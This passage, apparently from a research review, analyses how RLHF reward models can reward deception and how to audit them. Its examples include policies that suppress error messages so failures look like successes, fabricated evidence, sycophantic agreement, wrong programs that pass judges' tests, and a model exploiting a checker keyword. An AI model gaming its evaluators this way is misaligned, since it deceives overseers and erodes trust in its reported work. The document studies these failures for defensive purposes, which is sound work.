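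Part of the gap may also come from style. The researchers produced one set of responses by telling a model to support the user and the other by telling it to put accuracy first. The agreeing responses may therefore have sounded more encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. They also note that deployed systems often use much larger reward models. They tested finished reward models without examining the choices used to train them, so the gaps can't be traced to particular mistakes by raters.

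### Tired or distressed raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that a rater's condition can leave a pattern in the judgments, even though lapses caused by tiredness look scattered. Suppose a fifth of all judgments come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain style. The overall preference for it rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or three percentage points. If raters would otherwise split evenly, the rate moves from 50 to 53 percent, and the fitted score gap rises by about 0.12.

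The reward model has no information about which raters were under strain, so it can't confine the effect to them and always scores the favoured style slightly higher. A condition that affects some people on some days becomes a small but constant reward, as the consistency reply describes. This happens only if strained raters favour something visible in the responses. If strain makes them choose at random, it shrinks every score gap and gives no style an advantage.

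A small change in the raters' error rate shifts the score gap more when raters are usually right. Moving from 50 to 53 percent changes the gap by 0.12, but moving from 5 to 8 percent changes it by 0.50, from −2.94 to −2.44. In the second case, the reward model would still penalise the output, but less.

Adding raters doesn't remove the shift if the new ones work in the same conditions. It also improves the precision of the data less than it would if the raters' judgments were independent. With clusters of 200 workers and a correlation of 0.1 between judgments in the same cluster, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

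These figures are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see disturbing material under heavy workloads. Nobody has shown that strain changes preference rankings in RLHF. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters under strain will favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation, and propose ways to test this. For now, the argument shows how such a bias could enter a reward model but gives no reason to think it is large.

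### When raters can't see what went wrong

More careful raters could catch an invented citation by looking it up, but they would have done little better with the robot hand. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns from people who see only part of what an AI did.

In their model, raters know their view is incomplete. A rater considers what might have produced the visible evidence and judges the output by its expected value. Standard RLHF treats this judgment as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns how good each sequence of events looks to the rater, which may differ from how good it is.

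G is the true value of what happened, and G_obs is the value the rater would expect from the visible part. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. So G_obs − G equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error.

A policy that looks best but isn't has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than a policy that is truly best but doesn't look it, so its average value of G_obs minus G must be greater. This requires a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. Lang and colleagues call a rise in overestimation that makes the policy look better "deceptive inflation". They call a fall in underestimation that comes with a real loss of value "overjustification", as when an AI wastes effort on displaying its good work. They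 prove that the policy that looks best must show at least one of the two, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater.

The paper's main example is an AI assistant that has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. If the CUDA installation fails, the log shows an error, unless the assistant has added an instruction to suppress error messages. In that case, the log looks the same as if the assistant had never tried to install CUDA.

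In the researchers' illustration, installing the driver is worth +1 and a visible error costs 5, so a visible failure scores −4 in total. A log that shows only the driver is ambiguous. Suppose the rater would value a concealed failure at −6, a figure chosen here for the sake of the arithmetic, and puts the chance of concealment at p. The expected value of the ambiguous log is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−6) = 1 − 7p

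This is higher than −4 whenever p is below about 0.71. So even a rater who suspects concealment half the time will prefer the ambiguous log to a definite failure, and will teach the policy to hide its errors.

In the researchers' simulations, standard RLHF produced a policy that hid errors when the rater put the chance of concealment at 50 percent. The level of suspicion at which the policy stopped hiding them matched the theoretical prediction. But in a companion example where a successful installation leaves no message, a rater who doubts that the installation happened teaches the assistant to produce long logs that nobody wants.

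The researchers also tried giving the learning algorithm a correct account of what the rater could and couldn't see. The algorithm then found the policy that was actually best in three of four test cases, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the case where the rater suspected concealment half the time. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without suppression, so the rater's choices don't reveal which of the two the rater would prefer.

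Hidden errors, as in the robot hand example, are an extreme case of rater mistakes that follow a consistent pattern, and more data only makes the reward model more confident in those mistakes. Giving the reward model extra information doesn't help by itself either. If its input includes the instruction that suppresses errors, it learns to score that instruction highly, because it is trained to predict the ratings of people who couldn't see it.

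The theorem describes the best possible policy under a reward learned from unlimited comparisons, and real training may stop well short of that. The definition of deceptive inflation requires no intention and no internal representation of the rater, so a simple habit of suppressing errors would satisfy it.

### Auditing a reward model

Before training a policy against a reward model, developers can directly measure whether it has averaged out its raters' mistakes. The audit has four steps.

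1. Label a sample of comparisons with known truth. In the citation example, auditors look up every cited paper, or plant invented ones, and record how often raters preferred the invention. Agreement among raters is no substitute. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out, annotation errors can bias later results even when agreement is high. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a related criticism of the usual test of reward models, which compares their scores with fresh human choices: if the same group of people supplied those choices, the test can't reveal a bias they share. The sample needn't be huge. If 100 of 400 comparisons involve polished inventions and raters prefer 65 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 74 percent, which is clearly above half.

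2. Look for features that predict the lapses. Auditors can list candidates, such as polish, length, a confident tone, agreement with the user, or the absence of evidence that the rater would need. They fit a simple prediction on half the sample and test it on the other half. If it does no better than the overall lapse rate, the lapses are scattered as far as those features go. A large reward model might still detect something that the auditors didn't think to list, so they should also check whether it gives higher scores to the inventions that fooled people than to the ones that didn't. This check has to use comparisons that the reward model never trained on.

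3. Add or remove the feature in matched outputs. For each prompt, auditors write four versions of an answer: honest and plain, honest and polished, false and plain, false and polished. Everything else should stay as similar as possible, including length and tone, to avoid the confound in the sycophancy measurements. They repeat this in unrelated domains, such as medical advice, legal questions and reports on software tests, where polish might mean exact dosages, case numbers or detailed results. Some of these domains should be ones in which raters rarely made mistakes, or that the preference data barely covered.

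4. Compare the reward model's scores within each set of four. Only differences between answers to the same prompt are meaningful. Two differences matter most. The false, polished answer minus the honest, plain one shows whether a policy could gain by deceiving when it has no honest way to look polished. The false, polished answer minus the honest, polished one shows whether falsehood costs anything once both answers look equally good. Auditors should report the share of prompts on which each difference is positive, separately for each domain, since an overall average can hide a group in which deception pays.

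The same steps work for a language model that acts as a judge. If the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring, its score for the same answer may vary between attempts. Auditors then also need to have the judge score each answer several times to measure its consistency, which the consistency reply assumes.

### What SEAL found

Published studies have already done several parts of this audit. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. It compared a small open reward model before and after training on that dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended targets, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were features the reward model might pick up by accident.

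The researchers then estimated how many points each feature added to a text's score when the others stayed the same, which they call its feature imprint. Training on the dataset of human comparisons raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to +2.09. It lowered the imprint of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, which reduced the reward for good style without removing it. This is some evidence that a reward model can give points for eloquence itself, although an eloquent answer may also be better in ways that the labels didn't capture.

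The trained reward model disagreed with the human choice in 26 percent of pairs. Revel and colleagues took the human choices as correct, so this figure doesn't measure how often the reward model rewarded deception. In some of these pairs, the reward model may have averaged out a human mistake. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the humans on 86 percent of the pairs where the reward model matched the human choice both before and after training, but on only 34 percent of the pairs where it disagreed with the human choice both times. The two models could be right where the humans were wrong, or they could share a bias, and telling which would require labels known to be correct. Many of the pairs were also hard to tell apart, and the labelling model had no preference in 73 percent of them.

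In a test like the third step of the audit, the researchers also had a language model change the style of a random 1 percent of the pairs while preserving their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell by three percentage points, to 71 percent. Of the features they tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the text people had preferred became less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would switch to disagreeing with them rose by about 13 percent. So tone alone could change the ranking, but the effect was modest, and the test didn't cover false claims or compare unrelated domains.

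### Averaging or spreading

In a full audit, different patterns of scores would support different conclusions about the consistency reply.

| Result in the matched outputs | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| False answers score below honest, plain ones in every domain, with or without polish | The reward model has averaged the lapses out |
| False, polished answers score above honest, plain ones, but only in domains where raters often made that mistake | The reward model has copied the lapses without spreading them |
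| False, polished answers score above honest, plain ones in most domains, including those where raters rarely made the mistake | The reward for the pattern has spread |
| Polish raises scores in most domains, but honest, polished answers stay well ahead of false, polished ones | The reward model pays for polish and still penalises falsehood |

The first result would show that the consistency reply is wrong about that reward model, at least for the features in the audit. The second would support a limited version of the reply, in which a policy could learn to invent citations in literature summaries but would have no similar incentive elsewhere. The third is the result to expect if the reply is right. It would be most convincing if the score gaps were also similar in size across domains, since a gap of +0.6 in one domain and +0.05 in another would create incentives of very different strengths.

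If the fourth result appears together with the second or the third, a policy that can find real evidence would get more reward by polishing honest work than by deceiving, so the incentive to deceive would be limited to prompts where honest work looks plain. Developers could reduce that incentive by adding comparisons in which an honest admission of ignorance is preferred to a polished falsehood.

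The sycophancy measurements are the closest published evidence on whether a reward model extends raters' mistakes to other kinds of cases. They fall between the second and third results, because the reward models favoured false agreement on a similar share of prompts in several sets of questions, but on a minority of prompts in each. However, all the questions were factual, and the researchers didn't compare the scores with the mistakes of the raters who had trained the reward models, so we can't tell from them whether the preference had spread beyond the kinds of cases those raters got wrong.

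## Calculating what consistency adds to the training signal

If a reward model scores polished fabrications above honest summaries, the policy will earn a steady reward for something that raters would have approved only sometimes. According to the consistency reply, this steadiness is part of the danger. We can test that claim by holding the average reward fixed and changing only how consistently the policy receives it. Worked figures in this section without a cited source are original calculations, and each holds only under its stated assumptions.

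### Equal averages, equal expected updates

Most RLHF training uses some form of policy gradient. The policy produces an output y for a prompt x and receives a reward R, and the algorithm then changes the weights by

learning rate × (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives output y for prompt x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. The baseline b is usually an estimate of the average reward for the prompt, so training makes outputs with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely.

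Suppose raters approve a particular invented citation one time in five, so R is 1 in a fifth of cases and 0 in the rest. The direction ∇ log π depends on the prompt, the output and the current weights, and it is the same whether or not the rater was tired. The average update therefore equals the update from a steady reward of 0.2:

E[R × ∇ log π(y | x)] = E[R̄(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)]

where R̄(x, y) is the average reward for that output to that prompt. So consistency alone adds nothing on average. Turner's "gradient starved" factor doesn't alter this, because it belongs to ∇ log π and shrinks both updates equally.

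The argument assumes that the update is proportional to the reward, that the baseline is independent of the reward this output happened to get, and that the reward model reproduces the raters' averages. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns log-odds instead, which changes the size of the gap between two outputs but not its sign.

Let p be the share of summaries that contain an invention, and let Δ be their average reward minus the average reward of honest summaries. The expected change in the log-odds of inventing is proportional to p(1 − p)Δ. Inventions therefore become more common whenever Δ is positive, however rare they are at first, and less common whenever Δ is negative. Rarity can slow this change a lot. If Δ stays constant, inventions that start in 1 in 10,000 summaries take about 93 times as long to reach half of all summaries as inventions that start in 1 in 100.

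If raters approve 70 percent of honest summaries and 20 percent of inventions, the model stops inventing, as Turner expects. A reward model that always scored them 0.7 and 0.2 would have the same effect with less noise. But on prompts where no relevant study exists, raters may approve an honest admission only 15 percent of the time. The model then invents more often, even though raters reject four out of five inventions and nothing predicts which ones they will approve. Occasional reward is enough to reinforce invention when honest answers are rewarded even less often, so no reward model is needed.

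Experiments with noisy automatic checkers mostly fit this account. *Checking the Checkers* shows that if a pass-or-fail checker randomly accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones, the expected reward gap between right and wrong answers is multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With error rates of 20 and 10 percent, J is 0.7, so the expected update still favors right answers. In one experiment that the synthesis reports, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, and the language model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5 to 72 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76 percent with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30 percent, where J is 0.4, so training can fail even when the expected update favors right answers.

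Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested the growth rule more directly. They changed how much a reward model rewarded headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before any reinforcement learning, they sampled the policy's outputs and calculated the within-prompt covariance between each feature and the change in reward. For a feature that is present or absent, this covariance is exactly p(1 − p)Δ. The covariance predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast had the same sign at all six starting policies, and it explained 82 percent of the standardised change after 200 steps. Following a rule fixed in advance, the researchers excluded two of their eight edits, under which many responses reached the length limit.

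These were features of style in a small model, and the forecast works only over a short stretch of training. When the researchers used the same method to rank edits by how much undeserved reward the policy would gain, the ranking was nearly right over the first 30 steps but had reversed by step 200. They tentatively link the reversal to how far the policies had moved from the outputs used in the forecast.

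### When the reward model changes the average

The average itself changes if the reward model carries a pattern into contexts where raters would have caught it.

Suppose 30 percent of prompts ask for literature summaries, where polished inventions fool raters and earn 0.3 more than honest work. The other 70 percent ask for medical or legal advice, where raters check more carefully and inventions earn 0.6 less. The overall gap is

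0.3 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.33

A policy with one general tendency to invent would lose it if it learned directly from these raters. If a reward model learned the pattern from the literature summaries and applied it everywhere, the gap would be +0.3 and the tendency would grow. A policy that could tell the contexts apart would learn to invent only in literature summaries if it learned from the raters, but in every context if it learned from the reward model.

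This is the strongest part of the consistency reply, but it depends entirely on how widely the pattern extends. An erratic evaluator with the same average scores would produce the same expected update. Low variance in the scores therefore cannot replace the audit's comparison across domains.

### How Adam treats irregular rewards

Developers rarely apply the plain policy gradient. They often use Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set each step. Adam therefore takes smaller steps for a weight whose gradient fluctuates than for one whose gradient is steady, even if the two gradients have the same average.

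With one sample per batch, a reward of 0.01 that arrives every time produces an Adam step 10 times larger than a reward of 1 that arrives 1 percent of the time. This assumes that both rewards are measured from the baseline, that every sample shows the behaviour, that samples differ only in their reward, and that Adam's running averages have settled. The occasional reward gives a gradient with an average of 0.01 and a root mean square of 0.1, so Adam's step is 0.1 times the learning rate. For the steady reward both figures are 0.01, so the step is the full learning rate.

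A larger batch averages out most of the irregularity before Adam computes its step. If the irregular reward arrives a fraction q of the time and the batch holds B samples, the steady reward's step is larger by a factor of √(1 + (1 − q) / (qB)).

| Samples per batch | Reward arrives 1% of the time | Reward arrives 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 64 | 1.6 times | 1.03 times |
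| 512 | 1.09 times | 1.004 times |
| 1,000 | 1.05 times | 1.002 times |

At the batch sizes used for language models, Adam gives consistency only a small advantage if the behaviour is common, but a larger one if it is rare. When one sample in 100 contains an invention, a batch of 1,000 holds about ten, and the advantage of a consistent reward over one that arrives 1 percent of the time goes back up to 3.2 times. That figure assumes that nothing else affects the weights involved. Real weights take part in many behaviours, whose gradients add noise to both cases and bring the ratio closer to 1.

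### Rewards compared within a group

Some algorithms also rescale the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is widely used to train reasoning models, samples several outputs for each prompt and converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If eight outputs are tied except that the reward model adds 0.01 to one containing a polished invention, the group's standard deviation is also tiny, and that output's advantage is 2.65, the same as if the bonus were a whole point. If the bonus is instead a whole point in 1 percent of cases and zero otherwise, the advantage is 2.65 in those cases and zero in the rest, which averages 0.026. The average bonus is the same, but the steady one has a hundred times the effect, because dividing by the standard deviation breaks the proportionality that the expected-update argument relies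 on.

This effect depends on the outputs being otherwise tied. If their other merits vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the steady and the irregular bonus each add about 0.02 to the invention's average advantage, so consistency hardly matters. Exact ties are unusual when a reward model gives finely graded scores. *Checking the Checkers* notes that they are common with pass-or-fail checks, where they normally produce no update. A setup that adds a small learned style score to a pass-or-fail check would be the most exposed, since the style score would be the whole signal on every tied prompt. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the effect by leaving out the division by the standard deviation.

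### An experiment with equal average fines

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published test of whether regularity matters when the average is held fixed, using penalties. A small proxy reward model scored the policy's outputs, and two stronger reward models stood in for true quality. The researchers audited a random 2, 5 or 20 percent of outputs. An audited output received the stronger models' score, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. The fine was 50, 20 or 5 times the excess, respectively, so the expected fine for a given excess was the same at each audit rate.

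Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones. Each tenfold increase in the frequency of audits raised the trained policy's win rate against its starting point by about 4 percentage points, as judged by separate language models. Auditing 2 percent of outputs gave a win rate of 67.2 percent, barely above the 66.6 percent with no audits. The researchers attribute part of this to variance. They did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so a few fined samples dominated each update when fines were rare. The most extreme advantage was −28.7 with rare fines and −7.5 with frequent ones.

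Auditing more often also puts more accurate scores into training, which could explain some of the difference. A control with 5 percent audits and no fines gained 1.4 points over no audits, so accurate scores probably aren't the whole explanation. The result supports the critics' intuition that a model can learn more from a regular signal than from an irregular one with the same average, even with 512 samples per step. The experiment didn't test rewards in place of fines.

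### Errors that a policy can find again

If approval earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, and raters mistakenly approve 20 percent of fabrications regardless of wording, then every fabrication earns 0.2 on average and the policy can't do better by rewording it. If the reward model instead always approves a particular fifth of fabrications and always rejects the rest, the average is still 0.2 at first, but the policy can learn to produce the ones that are approved.

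Suppose 10 percent of summaries contain inventions and every honest summary earns 0.5. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies an output's weight by e raised to its average reward, a standard idealisation of a policy update. After eight rounds, inventions fall to 1 percent of summaries if the lapses are scattered, but rise to 55 percent if the error is fixed. With the fixed error, they first dip to about 8 percent because training initially removes failed inventions faster than it multiplies successful ones. Someone who checked after two rounds would therefore conclude that the problem was going away.

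Shapira and colleagues prove that under light training, the sign of the average reward gap determines whether a behaviour becomes more common. Under heavier training, the outcome depends on an average that gives exponentially more weight to high scores, and they show that a few very high-scoring outputs can reverse the direction of the change.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built errors into a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, a small Qwen model still reached 82 percent accuracy, compared with 86 percent under a perfect checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, because the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model mostly put the word in front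 of sound working, and accuracy levelled off at 64 percent.

The researchers then made the "python" error less reliable. When it worked 80 percent of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50 percent the model stopped exploiting it. Reducing the reliability also reduced the average reward, so these results are not clear evidence that consistency matters. The models began with about 20 percent of answers correct and could reach about 90 percent, so a trick with an average reward of 0.5 was better than honest arithmetic at the start and worse by the end. The average-reward rule can therefore explain why the model stopped using the trick, even if consistency had no effect. Separating the two explanations would require comparing a reward of 0.5 every time with a reward of 1 half the time.

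The same experiments show that "however rare it is at first" does not always hold. Some phrases that the checker always accepted never took over, because they were uncommon and tended to come with wrong answers. A plausible reason is that correct arithmetic improved faster, so the gap in reward had nearly closed before these phrases could spread. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the error had no effect on it.

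Some developers change the reward model during training to try to stop the policy from returning to the same error. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) does this with information from the policy's internal states, and gives the example of a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly.

### When scattered errors are worse

Fixed errors aren't always more dangerous than random ones. Developers often sample many outputs and keep the one with the highest score, either to answer a user or to collect examples for further training. Suppose they keep the best of 100 samples, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being deceptive. Suppose also that a deceptive sample ranks first if it fools the evaluator and below every honest sample if it doesn't.

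If each deceptive sample has its own independent 20 percent chance of fooling the evaluator, the chance that a deceptive sample wins is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)¹⁰⁰ = 18 percent

If the evaluator is instead always fooled on a fixed 20 percent of prompts and never on the others, the chance is

0.2 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 13 percent

The evaluators make mistakes equally often, but scattered mistakes do more damage because each deceptive sample has a separate chance of being misjudged. With 1,000 samples, scattered mistakes affect 86 percent of prompts, while the fixed error affects 20 percent, which is the most it can ever affect.

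The result depends on how the evaluator's errors are distributed across answers to the same prompt. If the errors are fixed but depend on the wording, so that different samples for one prompt succeed or fail independently, the chance returns to 18 percent. An auditor therefore needs to know whether an evaluator that approves one deceptive answer to a prompt would also approve the others.

### The penalty for drifting

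In most RLHF setups, the reward competes with the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which has the weight β. If training found the best possible trade-off, it would give each output the probability

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the reference model. The odds of a polished invention against a plain, honest summary would then change by a factor of exp(Δ / β), with Δ now the gap between their reward-model scores. Take the gap of 0.62 from the earlier two-group example and an invention that starts at 1 percent. With β = 1 it ends at 1.8 percent, with β = 0.1 at 83 percent, and with β = 0.05 at more than 99.9 percent.

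The formula also shows why scattered lapses can do lasting harm under a penalty without changing the direction of learning. In the same example, scattered lapses shrank the gap against inventions from 2.94 to 1.39. At β = 1, a policy that began with inventions in half its summaries would end with them in 20 percent instead of 5 percent. At β = 0.1, both figures would be below one in a million.

When the penalty weight β is small, a low starting probability does little to keep a bad output from becoming common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The worst has the highest reward and a starting probability of 2 percent, and the other two start at 49 percent each. To become as likely as either of them, the worst output needs a reward that is higher by only β × ln(24.5), or 3.2β. An output that starts a million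 times rarer than the honest one needs a gap of 13.8β, which is 0.69 at β = 0.05.

Training is unlikely to reinforce very rare outputs because the policy seldom produces them and, as Turner points out, a policy learns only from what it tries. This protects against such outputs more than the penalty does. The main runs in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* used 600 steps of 512 samples, or about 307,000 outputs, so an output with a one-in-a-million chance per sample would have had roughly one chance in four of appearing even once.

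Actual training doesn't reach the optimum in the formula. The penalty grows roughly with the square of the distance from the reference model, so it is very small for small moves, and the reward dominates at first. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues changed a reward model partway through training, the policy's initial response didn't depend on β. The response later levelled off at about half of what the formula implies, which they suggest may reflect some additional restraint in the training process. β alone is not enough to predict how far a policy will move from the reference model.

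### The over-optimisation curves

Researchers have known since at least 2020 that weakening the penalty too far makes a model's outputs worse. In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to write summaries under penalties of different strengths. As the penalty fell, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. The over-optimised summaries contained oddities such as tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". These seem to come from the reward model's own errors, since raters probably wouldn't have approved them often.

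Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect systematically in 2022, in an experiment Lambert describes in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled the comparisons in place of human raters. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the large model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell. With larger proxies, the peak came later and the fall was more gradual. The pattern was similar whether they used reinforcement learning or chose the best of many samples, though reinforcement learning moved about ten times further from the starting model.

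The large model defined what was good in that experiment, so the proxies had no rater mistakes to learn. The policy could still exploit them because they had learned imperfectly. A reward model can thus add exploitable patterns to the ones it learns from raters, which strengthens the case for worrying about reward models but weakens the claim that rater mistakes are the source. Stiennon and colleagues' experiment did involve people, but it used their preferences as the final measure, so it couldn't have detected summaries that fooled them. Wentworth raised this limitation with Davis.

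This pattern can also occur without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, reports similar declines with direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons without training a reward model first. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last.

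### Measurements since 2025

One public example is an April 2025 OpenAI update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, approve of almost anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to Lambert, training had included a reward model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and under reinforcement learning that signal outweighed the main rewards. The update did well in offline tests and trial users preferred it, although some expert testers felt that something was off.

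The most detailed recent curves are in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, which used policies and proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters and a penalty weight of 0.005. By the end of training, 41 to 66 percent of the gain in the proxy's score was not matched by a gain in the stronger models' scores. In one run, this share rose from 7 percent at step 50 to 39 percent at step 600. The proxy was equally consistent throughout, so the share grew because of what the policy had learned to produce.

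True quality, as measured by the stronger models, levelled off instead of collapsing, which Wang, Du and colleagues credit to the penalty. When they cut its weight to 0.001 in an exploratory run, quality fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 at weights of 0.01 and 0.05. These declines are much smaller than one might expect from the older curves.

The amount of data used to train the reward model made a larger difference. When the researchers chose the best of 64 samples, the unsupported share of the gain averaged 42 percent with proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25 percent with 20,000 and 17 percent with 80,000. But the stronger reward models used as the standard had also chosen the preferred answers in those comparisons. With more data, the proxies matched the stronger models' judgments more closely, and would also have learned any mistakes in them.

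## Checking whether training produces misleading outputs, and whether changing the evaluator stops it

A stronger reward model can show that a policy's score has risen without its quality improving, but testing whether the policy's outputs fool people requires people to judge outputs whose correctness the researchers already know. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) collected about 150 hours of such judgments on outputs from before and after RLHF in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

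### Judges with three to ten minutes

In one task, a policy built on Llama-2-7B answered reading comprehension questions by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. Each question was about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). In the other task, a policy built on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every benchmark test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

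For reading comprehension, the researchers trained separate policies against two reward models. They used a task-specific model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The correlation between the rule's results and human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

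The judges didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. For reading comprehension, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Training setup | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
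|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any setup. The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing the wrong outputs were. The judges spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't paying less attention.

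The policy made up evidence even before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the made-up evidence fitted the chosen answer better, and the arguments contradicted themselves less often. The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges had to rely on their tests. Many of these programs passed all three to five tests a judge had written, although training had never used those tests. One program passed all of the judge's tests but only 27 percent of the benchmark's.

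Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict the judges' tests. A simpler explanation is that the judges and the training rule both used easy inputs. A program that handles easy inputs but fails on hard ones passes both sets of tests, even if the policy has learned nothing about the judges.

The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the RLHF policy. We would expect this if the policy had no internal sign that its program was wrong, but the probe may have been detecting the wrong sign.

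In a control run, the researchers used the same method but rewarded outputs for actually being correct. Correctness rose, and the judges' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. Checking outputs against the right answer is at least as consistent as scoring them with a reward model, so consistent scoring teaches a policy to persuade only if the evaluator also rewards persuasion.

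### A reward model that never saw the story

Other researchers later examined the study's code and found a serious problem in the reading task. The code cut each story to its first 482 tokens before passing it to the policy. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 88.6 percent of the training stories and 86.4 percent of the validation stories as insufficient.

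The reward model never received the story. This is consistent with the original paper's list of training inputs, which includes the question, the possible answers and the policy's response, but not the story.

A rough calculation shows how little the policy could gain by being honest. If it answered correctly whenever the shortened story settled the question and guessed otherwise, its accuracy would be

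0.114 × 100% + 0.886 × 50% = 56%

The original policy started at about 52 percent, so it could gain only about four points by reading more carefully, not counting any gains from partial clues. The reward model couldn't have detected even that improvement. When researchers re-examining the work repeated the original training, the policy ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

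They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, that could read longer inputs. They also told the policy to reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions so that it distrusted unverified quotations. Accuracy then rose with the reward, from about 50 percent to above 70 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared.

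In a further run, the re-examiners kept the new model and instructions but shortened the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the story accounts for most of the gain. But the run didn't show reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling while reward rises, so the new model or the new instructions must have helped prevent it. They didn't test which.

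The re-examination covered only one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model, and it used no human judges. The original study found that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A policy whose accuracy stays flat could still be getting more persuasive, and only human judges could have detected that. The re-examination also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. It did not rerun that training with fixes.

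The original authors replied that the reward model's flaws were part of the design. They had not instructed the policy to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that hiding the story simulated realistic supervision, because people with limited time can't check long articles either, and that common training software also shortens inputs. They still called the deception unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

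Their point about supervision is reasonable for some settings, since a reward model for literature summaries may not have access to the cited papers. But in their experiment, the human judges had three minutes with the story, while the reward model had no access to it. The reward model's raters, from the earlier study that supplied the task-specific verdicts, also had a tool that verified quotations. The reward model therefore had less information than the people it stood in for.

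An evaluator that can't see the story has no basis for scoring two identical arguments differently, even if the story supports only one of them. True arguments then earn more reward only if they happen to read better, so training mainly improves how arguments read. This fits the theorem by Lang and colleagues that a policy optimised for appearances must either inflate its results or waste effort on displaying them. The effect doesn't depend on a pattern in the raters' mistakes or on consistent scoring, since an erratic evaluator that can't see the story would also reward only appearance.

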